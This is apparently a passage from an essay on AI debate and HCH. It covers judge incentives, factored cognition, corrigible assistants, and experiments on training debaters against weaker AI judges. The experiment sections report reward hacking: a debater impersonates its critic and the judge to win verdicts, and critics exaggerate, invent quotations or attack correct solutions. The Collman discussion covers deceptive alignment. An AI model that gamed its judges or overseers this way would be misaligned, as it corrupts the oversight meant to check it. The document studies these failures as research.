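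Under the squared-error rule, an honest judge earns at least 7.50 on average on any checkable question, even if she knows nothing and reports 50%, and 9.90 if she is 99% sure. If she can choose her cases, she will take the easy, checkable ones unless the developer offers a generous flat fee for the others. But with a flat fee, she loses nothing by ruling for Bob. Developers also have a reason to favour checkable questions, because they can use only those to tell whether their judges are any good.

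Most debate researchers also choose questions with ground truth. Carro and colleagues explain that subjects on which people hold strong opinions, such as divisive political questions, often lack an agreed answer, so an experiment on them could show that a debate changed people's minds but not that it improved their judgement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* limits its test to verifiable domains for a similar reason. Irving and Askell recommended starting with questions that have ground truth, but pointed out that debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, because developers could train directly on one if it existed. Paying judges for accuracy therefore works best on the questions where debate is least needed.

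Bowman hoped that judges trained on checkable questions would carry good habits over to harder ones, but called this a big open question. Habits might transfer even if payment stops, but the financial motive won't transfer if the judge can see that nobody will ever be able to score her verdict.

### Audits and weights

Random audits would make it harder for a judge to tell which of her verdicts will be checked. The developer has judges rule on all kinds of questions, then picks some at random for experts to investigate at length. If the developer audits 5% of debates and multiplies the payment by 20, an off-question verdict costs the judge $162 in an audited debate, which is still $8.10 on average. Audits let the developer pay for accuracy on questions that are expensive to check, such as whether the bridge's joint will fail under load. They don't help with questions that no investigation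 can settle, and they have to wait if the answer depends on events ten years away.

Auditors could also delete any verdict that rewarded an off-question answer before the developer trains on it. If they audit a share s of debates, the value of encouraging Bob falls from b to (1 − s)b. With b at 1,000, s would have to exceed 97.9% to deter a judge who is certain of Bob's claim, and auditing that many debates would in effect replace the judge with the auditors.

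To counter the pull towards trivial questions, the developer could multiply each payment by the importance of the question. A weight of 5 would raise the cost of the off-question verdict from 8.10 to 40.50 and give judges a reason to work on hard cases. The rule stays proper only if the weight is the same whichever answer proves correct. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the joint will fail, and the developer counts errors five times as heavily if it does. She then earns most by reporting

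(0.3 × 5) / (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.68,

so the developer hears 68% from someone who believes 30%.

Fixed weights let someone decide what matters before the debate, when no debater can influence the decision. But they can only direct effort among questions that people have thought to ask and can eventually check. If nobody suspects that the clinic's refrigerator has failed, the question of whether it works won't have a weight.

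The remedies compare as follows.

| Remedy | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding the output of human-judged debates | The wish to get Bob's plan to people now | Human time spent on answers nobody uses |
| Yes/no or multiple-choice answers | Off-question information as an answer | Open-ended answers, speed, and warnings that the question is mistaken |
| Rule-following judges | The weighing of consequences, until a debater argues them out of their principles | Large-scale screening, and a system that learns from inflexible values |
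| An advocate for the rules | Some weak arguments for an exception | Another system to train, with little effect unless it usually succeeds |
| Local judging with short statements | Long arguments for breaking the rules | Context, and chances to correct the judge's misunderstandings |
| A non-human judge trained on correct answers | Appeals to the judge's concern for the world | Exposure to other tricks, and no sense of which correct answers matter |
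| Payment by a proper scoring rule | Temptations worth less to the judge than the lost pay | Attention to important questions that nobody can check |
| Payment with random audits | The judge's knowledge of which verdicts will affect her pay | Expert investigations, and delay |
| Payment weighted by importance | The preference for easy, trivial questions among those that can be checked | Agreement in advance on what matters |

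## How does an idealised human deliberation decide which questions matter?

Weighting a judge's pay by importance works only if someone decides beforehand how much each question matters. HCH is an imagined tree in which copies of one person consult further copies. It describes how that person might decide such things with almost unlimited help, and without any of the copies having to persuade a judge. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016) presents HCH as the best way he knew to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

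### What makes the judgement enlightened

People often appeal to what someone would think on reflection without saying how long she reflects or what she can look up. Christiano earlier tried to specify these details by imagining a person who spends a few days on a question. She has ordinary tools, such as programming and conversation, and an oracle that immediately tells her what she would conclude about any other question after the same process. In HCH, the oracle is replaced by a machine that perfectly imitates her, including her use of the machine.

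One reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that its definition describes a family of schemes, one for each combination of person and time allowed per copy. A cautious surgeon and an ambitious property developer would have different enlightened judgements about what matters, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. Christiano hoped for a person who is "suitably prudent and wise".

Each copy in the HCH tree thinks only briefly, so HCH is more like an enormous bureaucracy staffed by copies of one person than like one person reflecting for ten thousand years. It can match that long reflection only if people can divide hard thinking into short, separate tasks, an assumption that researchers call factored cognition.

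Another reader asked what a limited tree could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions, in a hierarchy of ten levels. Counting the person at the top as the first level, the tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹, or about 1.1 billion, people, who together do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could also pass each other pointers to material instead of the material itself. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader was too, because a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. The same doubt applies to judgements of importance, since a mathematician may need months to see why a result matters and each copy in this tree has only a day.

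### Buying a house with 44,000 copies

Suppose a woman is deciding where to buy a house. She would consider 100 cities, each with 20 neighbourhoods, and she cares about 20 features of a neighbourhood, such as safety, price and how easy it is to walk around. With enough time, she would visit every neighbourhood and examine every feature. If she had many copies of herself, she could divide this work among them.

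She splits the 2,000 neighbourhoods into two halves, asks one copy to find the best neighbourhood in each half, and compares the two winners. Each copy splits its own list in the same way. After about 11 splits, a copy has only one neighbourhood left and asks 20 more copies to examine one feature each. The tree therefore has 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 questions at its leaves. Above the leaves, 2,000 copies each form an overall view of one neighbourhood, and 1,999 people, including the woman herself, each compare two neighbourhoods. If every task takes an hour, the 43,999 people do about 22 years of full-time work, but they finish in 13 hours because they work in parallel.

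The leaves mostly collect facts. The woman's view of what matters comes in higher up, when she and her copies combine the replies, and it can change the recommendation even if every fact is correct. Suppose neighbourhood X scores 8 for safety and 4 for price, while Y scores 5 and 9. X wins by 28 to 24 if safety counts three times as much as price, but Y wins by 14 to 12 if they count equally.

Her view of what matters also determines which facts the copies collect. If she forgets to include flood risk among the 20 features, no copy looks into it for any of the 2,000 neighbourhoods. At least one of 2,000 different people would probably think of flooding, but 2,000 copies will probably all overlook it because they have the same memories and instructions.

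She can reduce this risk by asking explicitly which questions matter. Before comparing neighbourhoods, she could ask a copy what people most often regret about buying a house, and that copy could have others read surveys, insurance claims and court cases. They would almost certainly find flood risk. She could also ask whether she should move at all. HCH improves on her unaided judgement mainly by giving her time to investigate matters like these, which she would otherwise settle by habit. But she has to think of asking, and the copies who read the court cases have to recognise what is worth reporting.

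### News from a leaf

Suppose a copy at the bottom of the tree is looking up the price per square foot in one neighbourhood. In the planning records, she finds an engineer's letter warning that a dam above the city is cracking, and thirty thousand people live below it. The letter is irrelevant to the price, but it matters far more than the woman's choice of house.

A copy can communicate only by asking a new copy a question or replying to whoever asked her, so she can't alert the woman at the top directly. But her reply can contain more than an answer. A reader of Christiano's essay suggested that a copy might reply that she didn't know how to make progress, or that copies might pass along a record of how the original question had been divided. So the finder could write, "$310 per square foot. Also, the dam may be about to fail." If the rules allowed only a number, she couldn't pass on the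 warning.

In nearly every part of this tree, 12 people have to pass the warning on before it reaches the top: the finder, the copy who assesses the neighbourhood, and ten who compare neighbourhoods. If each has an independent 90% chance of passing it on, it arrives only 28% of the time. At 99%, it arrives 89% of the time. Real copies wouldn't be independent, since they share one character, so a woman who would always forward such a warning would forward it at every level. But the warning looks less relevant as it moves up. The copy assessing the neighbourhood can see that a dam matters to it. Further up, a copy who has already rejected that neighbourhood must remember to report a danger there.

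Telling every copy to forward anything important creates a different problem. If 1% of the 40,000 leaves produce an alarm, the woman receives 400 alarms, most of them false or trivial, so the copies in the middle have to filter. Suppose each forwards only the most serious alarm she receives. The woman then gets the one message that sounds most serious to her, which may not be about the dam. If the copies believed both a false report of a coming pandemic and a true report of a cracked dam, they would forward the pandemic report every time they compared the two.

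HCH has a good defence against false alarms, because any copy who receives one can start a new tree to check it. One copy could compare the engineer's letter with inspection reports while another finds out whether the engineer exists. A judge in a debate has only the debaters' arguments and her own limited time. In HCH, though, checking 400 alarms with 1,000 copies each would take 400,000 copies, about nine times as many as the search for a house. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the woman cares about matters she didn't ask about.

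If the warning survives, the woman has to choose her reply to the original question. She could name a neighbourhood, report the dam, or do both. HCH's answer is whatever she says, so the definition alone doesn't guarantee a direct answer.

### From HCH to debate and back

Christiano thought that HCH and debate were equivalent in the limit. He gave Demski an argument in two directions, where X is the number of minutes a person has.

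First, HCH can work out how a debate would go under optimal play. A debate with four turns and ten possible statements at each turn has 10,000 possible transcripts. For each opening statement, the person at the top asks a copy of themselves how well the first debater would do if both sides then played as well as possible. That copy asks the same about each possible reply, and so on. At the end of each branch, a copy reads one complete transcript for X minutes and gives a verdict. The copies above choose the best option for whichever debater is speaking, until the person at the top knows the best opening statement.

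In the other direction, a person with X minutes can judge a debate about what HCH would say. Suppose Alice claims that the woman's tree would recommend neighbourhood X, and Bob claims Y. They narrow the dispute to half of the list, then to a quarter, and finally to a single leaf, such as what a copy would report about safety in X. The judge is the same person as the copy and has the same amount of time, so she can settle the dispute by answering the leaf question herself. The debate reaches one of the 40,000 leaves in about 12 steps.

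Christiano added that the training methods for the two schemes also seemed extremely similar, differing less from each other than versions of the same scheme do. His rule for judges left open how much to infer when debaters could defend either of two answers, and he compared this to the question of when amplification gives good answers. Kosoy was sceptical of factored cognition but pointed out that debate might be useful without it, because an AI system could be much faster than humanity at finding answers that a person can fully understand. Demski liked this version better, and suggested that people who believe in factored cognition could use some form of HCH as the judge.

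Because the two schemes are equivalent, off-question answers are a problem for both if they are a problem for either. If a human judge would prefer Bob's plan for reducing existential risk to Alice's "4", a copy of that human at the end of a branch would too, and HCH would select Bob's plan as the best opening statement. If the copies in a tree would reply with news about the dam, an accurate debate about the tree's answer would produce the same news.

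In practice, a copy in HCH would find the engineer's letter only while looking for something else, or because someone asked about dams. A debater who already knows about the dam can mention it in the first turn, and has a reason to do so whenever the judge would reward it. Debate is therefore better at bringing up what the AI system already knows, but HCH puts less pressure on anyone to find the news that will most impress the judge.

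### Several answers can fit the definition

HCH defines an answer in terms of other answers from HCH, so the definition could be circular. If the woman responds to every question by putting the same question to a copy of herself, nobody ever works out an answer. Suppose she asks a machine that is meant to imitate her where to go on holiday, then repeats whatever it tells her. "Bali" and "Alaska" fit the definition equally well, because whichever one the machine gives, she will give the same answer.

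In mathematical terms, let f be a rule that assigns an answer to every question, and let T(f) be the rule that describes how the person would answer if she could consult f. HCH is a fixed point, meaning a rule for which

f = T(f).

Only one such rule exists if every chain of subquestions ends. The person answers the last question in each chain by herself, which determines the replies available to the copy above, and so on up to the top. If some chains never end, several rules may satisfy the equation.

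The reader who doubted that a day was enough for calculus suggested a more worrying case, in which HCH returns a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. If everyone consults the machine at least once before replying, the definition of HCH allows a tree in which everyone gives this answer to every question. The reader also suggested that HCH might be irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Christiano conceded that HCH isn't uniquely defined when chains of questions can loop. He wrote that if a bad solution exists, researchers have to work to rule it out and shouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

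Numbering the questions would remove the ambiguity. Each subquestion gets a number one lower than the question it came from, and a person who receives a zero has to answer alone. If f₀ is the unaided person, then f₁ = T(f₀), f₂ = T(f₁) and so on, and each step gives exactly one answer. Amplification builds up in a similar way. But a unique answer can still be a bad one. If one copy in a million happens to write a message that takes over its readers, a tree of 1.1 billion people contains about 1,100 such copies, and some of their messages may reach the top.

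Like the universal answer, the warning about the dam asks the reader to put aside her question and pass the message on. If she ignored all such messages, she would be safe from brainwashing but would never hear about the dam. Christiano described a broader version of this dilemma, in which a more guarded person makes the system more likely to reflect her interests but less capable. He didn't know whether a prudent person could achieve both.

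### Would the people inside answer what they are asked?

The habits of the imaginary copies in HCH matter because developers would build real systems that approximate them. In one of several approaches Christiano listed, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting the algorithm's own predictions. This system would probably predict HCH's answers less accurately than an algorithm trying to predict them directly, but it is easier to build. In another, a reinforcement learning algorithm produces whatever output a person will rate most highly after consulting the system. If the person would drop the question when something more important comes up, the first system learns to drop it too, and the second learns that dropping it earns a high rating.

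Collman raised this issue in Christiano's *AMA* ("ask me anything"), a public question session posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 28 April 2021. Every H, the human in these schemes, cares about some things more than about the task developers assign. Collman therefore expected H to choose outputs that served H's own values whenever these diverged from the task, so the output might have nothing to do with the question. He asked whether Christiano considered this insignificant, manageable or a hard part of the problem.

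Christiano mostly didn't think this was a major issue, though he wasn't sure exactly where he disagreed. He pictured H as a real process, like the data labeling AI companies already hire contractors to do. The contractors and the people who build the model discuss the labels, the values they might reflect, and the cases on which people disagree. If a worker acting as H kept abandoning questions to save the world, his colleagues could see what he was doing.

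Collman conceded that he had been thinking too much of an isolated human and too little of a human process. In the dam example, such a process would let a contractor who found the engineer's letter tell a supervisor, who could call the authorities. The contractor could then go back to writing about house prices and would not need to put the warning in his answer. HCH as Christiano defined it has no supervisor, but the people who produce the training data have one.

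### Bribes and good causes

Christiano also rejected the idea that H would face strange situations unprepared. He thought none of his proposals relied on H's behaviour carrying over to entirely new kinds of question, because developers would collect human data on the kinds that matter. In Collman's scenario, real people would therefore in effect face bribes or extortion at work from an AI system's outputs. Everyone would regard this as a bad outcome, and Christiano remarked that it would make the job stressful. Developers would flag any model that systematically produced such outputs, coach the contractors and discuss the difficult cases.

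Collman replied that he was thinking of persuasion more than extortion. When H has huge computing resources, or the person asking has great power to act, the most beneficial information H could give would often do more good than a direct answer. H wouldn't be taking a bribe by giving it, and this makes flagging harder, because a supervisor who reads the message may agree that it was worth sending. As in debate, allowing justified exceptions makes unjustified ones harder to detect.

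He accepted that his worry wasn't exactly about new kinds of question. The developers want to teach the system X, but they actually teach it the output of people trying to convey X. A capable model might notice a pattern in the differences between the two and infer something about those people.

Suppose contractors directly answer 10,000 questions from ordinary users. The data fit the rule "answer the question", but they fit "answer the question unless the person asking could do something far more important" equally well, because none of these users could. After deployment, a minister with a $10 billion budget asks about office furniture. The first rule leads to advice about desks, and the second to a proposal for spending the budget. Collman raised this possibility when he wrote that a question's content can reveal the asker's resources or motives, and that such differences between training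 and use seemed hard to avoid.

Christiano's reply still applies here, because developers can include questions from imaginary ministers in the training data. If contractors answer those directly too, the second rule no longer fits the data. This works for any difference the developers anticipate, but it doesn't help if the model can tell an imaginary minister from a real one.

### Working to stay on the project

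Collman described a contractor who would rather use the system's resources to send out beneficial information, but answers directly to avoid being removed from the project. Collman thought this made part of H "deceptively aligned". The term describes an AI system that behaves as its developers want during training because it has other goals and expects to lose its chance to pursue them if it misbehaves. Learning from a process that is partly deceptively aligned seemed unsafe to him.

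Suppose two contractors give the same 10,000 answers, but one believes that a reliable question-answering system is good for the world, while the other is waiting for a question on which he can act unobserved. Their answers provide identical training data for a model, and a supervisor can't use them to tell the contractors apart. Coaching may make this worse if the second contractor learns what supervisors object to and hides his opinions.

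But most employees do some work that they would drop if nobody paid them, and this seldom means they are plotting anything. The second contractor's motive could cause harm only if the model reproduced the motive as well as the answers, and then met a situation where the motive led to different behaviour. Collman didn't show that this would happen. The argument does give developers a reason to prefer contractors who agree with the project's purpose, and to check how the trained model behaves when it appears that nobody is watching.

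### How many value judgements does H make?

Christiano thought that H would make few value judgements and that the larger process would make most of them. H wouldn't need to be especially creative or wise, only to help construct a process that responds appropriately to evidence. In the search for a house, a copy who looks up prices doesn't decide how much price matters. Even the copies who compare neighbourhoods could learn how much weight to give each factor from a separate investigation of what the woman wants.

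Collman answered that every decision is an implicit value judgement, at least when H can reply in free text. The copy who looks up the price could use the same reply to report the dam. If she doesn't, she has judged, perhaps without noticing, that the price is what she should send.

Both claims can be true. Christiano's is that the tree's conclusion depends very little on the values of the person at a typical leaf, while Collman's is about what each person is free to do. That freedom matters only if people use it, and in an ordinary search almost none of the 40,000 copies would have a reason to. But the copies share their values, so if one would abandon her question for a sufficiently important cause, they all would. A person's attitude to important news may therefore have little effect usually, but decide the whole output when such news appears.

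Christiano also questioned the size of the problem. Contractors do sloppy work when nobody monitors them, and their errors can be systematic, even worse than random. He thought that developers could monitor for this, and that most such errors wouldn't add up to large-scale goal-directed behaviour within HCH. He saw the main danger as highly optimised outputs from an AI system, which could make H behave in harmful ways. Any human would find those cases hard, whatever their motives, and such outputs would probably cause problems in the outside world too. He expected differences in H's competence to matter more than differences in motivation.

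Collman was still inclined to see a significant issue, but he said he was too confused to get much beyond handwaving. He planned to write up the core of the worry more precisely, and thought it "very possible that any non-trivial substance evaporates under closer scrutiny." He was much less sure than he had been about debate three months earlier, when he expressed 99% confidence. The difference is reasonable, because an opponent in debate gains by finding the most persuasive case for ignoring the question, while nobody in HCH has that incentive unless a trained system starts competing for H's approval. Christiano also took that danger seriously.

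### Amplifying an assistant

Developers could instead build the tree from copies of a corrigible assistant, meaning an AI system that helps people stay informed about what it is doing, correct it and shut it down. Such an assistant tries to do what the person it works for would want, rather than what it would judge best by its own values, and leaves her in control of decisions she hasn't delegated.

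The assistant who finds the engineer's letter would report the price, mention the dam separately and ask whether to look into it. The human copy in the original tree might do the same, or she might decide that the dam matters more and use her whole reply, and any computing power she has, to deal with it. With assistants, the user still chooses between buying a house and calling the authorities. Assistants also give direct answers more reliably, because a direct answer is usually part of what the user wants.

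This removes much of the conflict that worried Collman. A human H who answers directly may be suppressing a wish to use the project's resources for something else, but a truly corrigible assistant has no such wish. Developers also get a clearer warning sign, because an assistant that used the price question to take charge of the dam would be exceeding its role even if its plan was good.

With 400 alarms, assistants in the middle of the tree would still have to guess which ones the user would want to hear about. An assistant that mentioned only dangers to the house would miss the dam's importance to everyone else, while one that mentioned everything would be useless. The assistants could ask the user for a general rule in advance, but she can't foresee every case.

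The tree also has a problem that a single assistant doesn't. Each assistant takes its instructions from the one above, and only the top assistant deals with the user. If an assistant in the middle misunderstands what she wants, those below it will faithfully help with the wrong task. A tree of forty thousand corrigible assistants therefore isn't necessarily corrigible as a whole, and developers would have to check that the user's corrections reach the bottom and that warnings from the bottom reach her.

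The developers also have to train the assistant before they can amplify it. If they train it to imitate a person playing an assistant, they again depend on a contractor who may or may not have the disposition they act out. The result of amplifying an assistant therefore depends on whether training gave it the right disposition, rather than on what a person would do with vast resources.

### Using HCH to measure manipulation

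HCH might also help to identify the judges whom a debater has manipulated. In one informal proposal, an AI system compares two predictions about a person. Let a be an action by the system, x a statement in words, q a question, and "null" the case in which the system does nothing. The action counts as free of manipulation, apart from conveying x, if over a range of questions

HCH(q) | a ≈ HCH(x, q) | null.

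The left side is what the person's HCH would answer after the action, and the right side is what it would answer if the system had done nothing and someone had included the statement x with the question. If the two agree, the action changed the person's considered views no more than the statement would have. The proposal uses HCH instead of the person's behaviour over the next hour because HCH is supposed to reflect her long-term preferences, which manipulation threatens most.

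To apply this to debate, let a be Bob's entire performance, x a plain statement of the news he reported, and q the question "Should Bob win?" The numbers below are invented probabilities that the judge's HCH would assign to "yes" in four cases.

| Bob's off-question answer | After Bob's full performance | After the plain statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and obviously important | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
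| False, but nobody in the tree can check it | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| True, but convincing only with a long proof | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| False, and convincing only because of jargon and flattery | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A large difference shows that Bob's performance did something the plain statement couldn't, but not whether he used a proof or flattery. A small difference shows that the news alone was enough, but the news may be a lie. These differences therefore don't distinguish the sound verdict in the first row from the unsound one in the second, or the third from the fourth.

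Adding the proof to x would bring the difference in the third row close to zero. But someone then has to decide which parts of Bob's performance count as proof. If x includes everything he wrote, the difference is close to zero in all four cases, because text was his only means of influencing the judge. The proposal acknowledges that x could be manipulative, and aims only to reduce other kinds of manipulation to those possible through text. It would be more useful against a debater who threatened the judge or altered what she saw on her screen.

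Critics found further problems. If the system can choose any x, it could point a gun at the person and then defend itself by finding an argument that would have left her in the same state of mind. So x has to be the information the action actually conveyed. A manipulation may also do great damage while changing very few answers. If the test averages over 1,000 questions and Bob has reversed only the answer to "Should Bob win?", the average changes by 0.1%. The proposal's defender suggested including questions about whether the person approves of the system's conduct. For a debate, the test should also weight the verdict itself heavily, which means deciding in advance that the verdict matters.

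Another critic asked why a system that can predict HCH shouldn't just ask HCH what to do. The defender hoped it would be easier to establish that a plan affects someone only through certain information than to work out all her considered views, but admitted having no strong argument for this. In a debate, the critic's suggestion looks better than the test. A good HCH could investigate Bob's claim with thousands of copies, and might expose the lie in the second row if any copy could find evidence against it. But developers would have only a system trained to predict HCH, and its predictions could be wrong in exactly the cases where the judge is wrong.

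Developers could still try a rough version with people. They would show Bob's full performance to one group of judges and a neutral summary of his claims to another, and investigate whenever the two groups disagreed widely. This would flag the flattery in the fourth row, but also the honest proof in the third. It would miss the lie in the second row, so developers would need to check separately whether the news was true.

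## What have experiments shown about what judges reward?

Experimenters test whether a debater has misled a judge by comparing the judge's verdicts with answers they already know, because nobody can run HCH to find out. In most recent work, the judge is an AI model and the tasks are mathematics, code or logic puzzles that a program can check.

### Training against a weaker judge

In experiments published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in three ways. In the first, the judge saw only Alice's solution. In the second, the judge also saw Bob's critique. In the third, a program rewarded Alice for matching the reference answer. Nobody can persuade the program, so the third result is a rough ceiling for the other two.

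On problems outside the training set, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the program. The critic improved peak accuracy by about 45% as much as the program did. The judge could solve only 66.7% of these problems by itself, so Alice's peak accuracy was higher than the judge's in all three cases.

A gain of two points is small. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that the critic raised the peak at 99.87%, but they concede that this is too high, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They care more that, with a critic, Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak instead of falling as training went on. A developer without reference answers can't see the peak and so doesn't know when to stop training.

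To measure the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let TP be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FN the correct ones it rejects, TN the incorrect ones it rejects and FP the incorrect ones it accepts. The coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The correlation coefficient between a judge's verdicts and correctness is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts 70 of those and rejects 15 of the 25 incorrect ones is right 85% of the time and has a coefficient of 0.58. If Alice then learns to persuade this judge, the judge might accept 74 of the correct solutions and 23 of the incorrect ones. The judge is still right 76% of the time, but the coefficient has dropped to 0.17. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking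 as a fall in this coefficient during training. Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily, and with one it stayed stable for much longer.

In one of their transcripts, the judge accepted a wrong answer to the following problem. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile in order, and the secretary types whichever is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters? Alice counted the 2⁷ = 128 sets of earlier letters that could still be on the pile, and assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may have already typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If k earlier letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, so the correct total is 704. Alice also added remarks to her solution as though Bob and the judge had made them, including "Bob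 can't find flaws" and "Easy win". The judge repeated her reasoning and voted for her.

By 30% of the way through training without a critic, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained this kind of impersonation. Over the course of training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

### Why critics needed a word limit

A critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, when Bob was winning almost every debate by length, Kenton and colleagues saw Alice's accuracy collapse. Bob could also read Alice's solution before writing, while she had to prepare for any possible attack. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, good and bad solutions earn her almost the same reward, so she has little to learn from.

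The researchers therefore limited the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for any excess. Bob could still reason privately at any length. Alice's peak accuracy was similar under all three limits. At 150 words, however, Bob used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game.

Many real errors can be explained within that limit. In one debate, Alice's answer depended on an equation having three positive solutions. Bob explained in fewer than 100 words that it has only one in the case she had chosen, and the judge ruled against her. Even with the limit, Bob wrote in capitals and called minor flaws catastrophic. When the researchers weakened the judge, he also invented quotations from Alice's solution. Kenton and colleagues now think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

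Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw the same tendency in a smaller experiment, described in *Research update*. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, for example by calling it incomplete as a proof. In the four-turn version, it first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

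Accuracy on unseen problems nevertheless kept rising. It ended higher than in the version without a critic and lower than in the version that based rewards on the true answers. The training method probably explains this. For each question, it compares eight debates and reinforces solutions that earn more than the average, so a biased judge can still train a debater well if the bias applies equally to good and bad answers. For example, if the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, most correct solutions go unrewarded, but they still earn more on average than incorrect ones, so the proposer learns to produce them.

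Wells and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because they ran each version once and put more work into the debate prompts than the comparison prompts. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, all the methods gave similar results. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of these problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

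Critics may also resort to bluster because persuading a judge of the truth is hard. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately, using the reference answers. He learned to label solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when they rewarded him for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suspect the judge was too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy, for him to learn from.

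Bob's instructions made little difference. In most runs, his prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but rarely by the end, because he got no reward when Alice won. The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to solve the problems instead. These results suggest that if the judge rewarded departures from the question, debaters would learn to depart from it even if a developer told them to stay on the subject.

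### Does the critic have to learn?

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training without changing any model. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and had a weaker model judge the results. To stand in for a trained debater, they drew n solutions at random from the pool and kept the one the judge liked best. In a pool of N solutions, the one that ranks r from the bottom comes out with probability

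(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The judge's favourite among 50 solutions is therefore selected 2% of the time when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. A larger n corresponds to harder training.

On programming questions, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the proposer win more often but be right less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. A critic also helped on formal mathematical proofs. On grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 test, selection improved accuracy by 20 percentage points even without a critic. A round of rebuttals helped further on the programs and puzzles but hurt on the proofs.

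Selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy. An ordinary prompted critic seemed to do as well as an optimised one, which would let debate run with far fewer resources. Kenton and colleagues, however, consider it essential to train both debaters together, because in their preliminary runs a critic that didn't learn was no better than having none.

The two results may be compatible. Alice had a long training run to discover what a fixed critic misses, whereas Gould and colleagues' proposer could only choose among solutions that Sonnet would have written anyway. Their method also treats each question separately, so it can't produce a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. They used only 28 questions in their main analysis, and say their results don't settle whether improving the critic is useful.

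### Checking a critic or taking its word

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when a critique improves a verdict, without training any debaters. A weaker judge assessed a stronger model's answers to 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles. In the comparison condition, the proposer chose its own answer and argued for it without a critic.

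The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. For correct answers, F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), and the score for incorrect answers is calculated the same way. If 75 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who accepts every answer gets 0.86 for the correct ones and 0 for the incorrect ones, for an average of 0.43. The table shows how a critic changed the macro-F1 score, in percentage points. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem for themselves.

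| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

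The critic helped in the first three pairings and had no significant effect in the others. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the last two pairings, the judges tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as though it were testimony, and checked the answer less often than they had without a critic.

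Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a well-supported hypothesis, not a law. The size of the gain also depended on the judge's prompt, with the first pairing gaining 7.3 points instead of 14.0 when the prompt was simpler.

In the successful pairings, judges accepted incorrect answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is useful for training, because accepting a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

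A commenter in the online discussion *When does debate help a weak judge* objected that this was "a scaffolded grader", not adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial. Their critic could agree with the proposer, and both could win. Their results therefore show what a judge can gain from a critic that doesn't benefit when the proposer loses. Wells and colleagues' critic, which did benefit when the proposer lost, learned to attack correct solutions.

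### People checking an AI's answer

People can also give too much weight to testimony. In *Confirmation Bias* (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues asked 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

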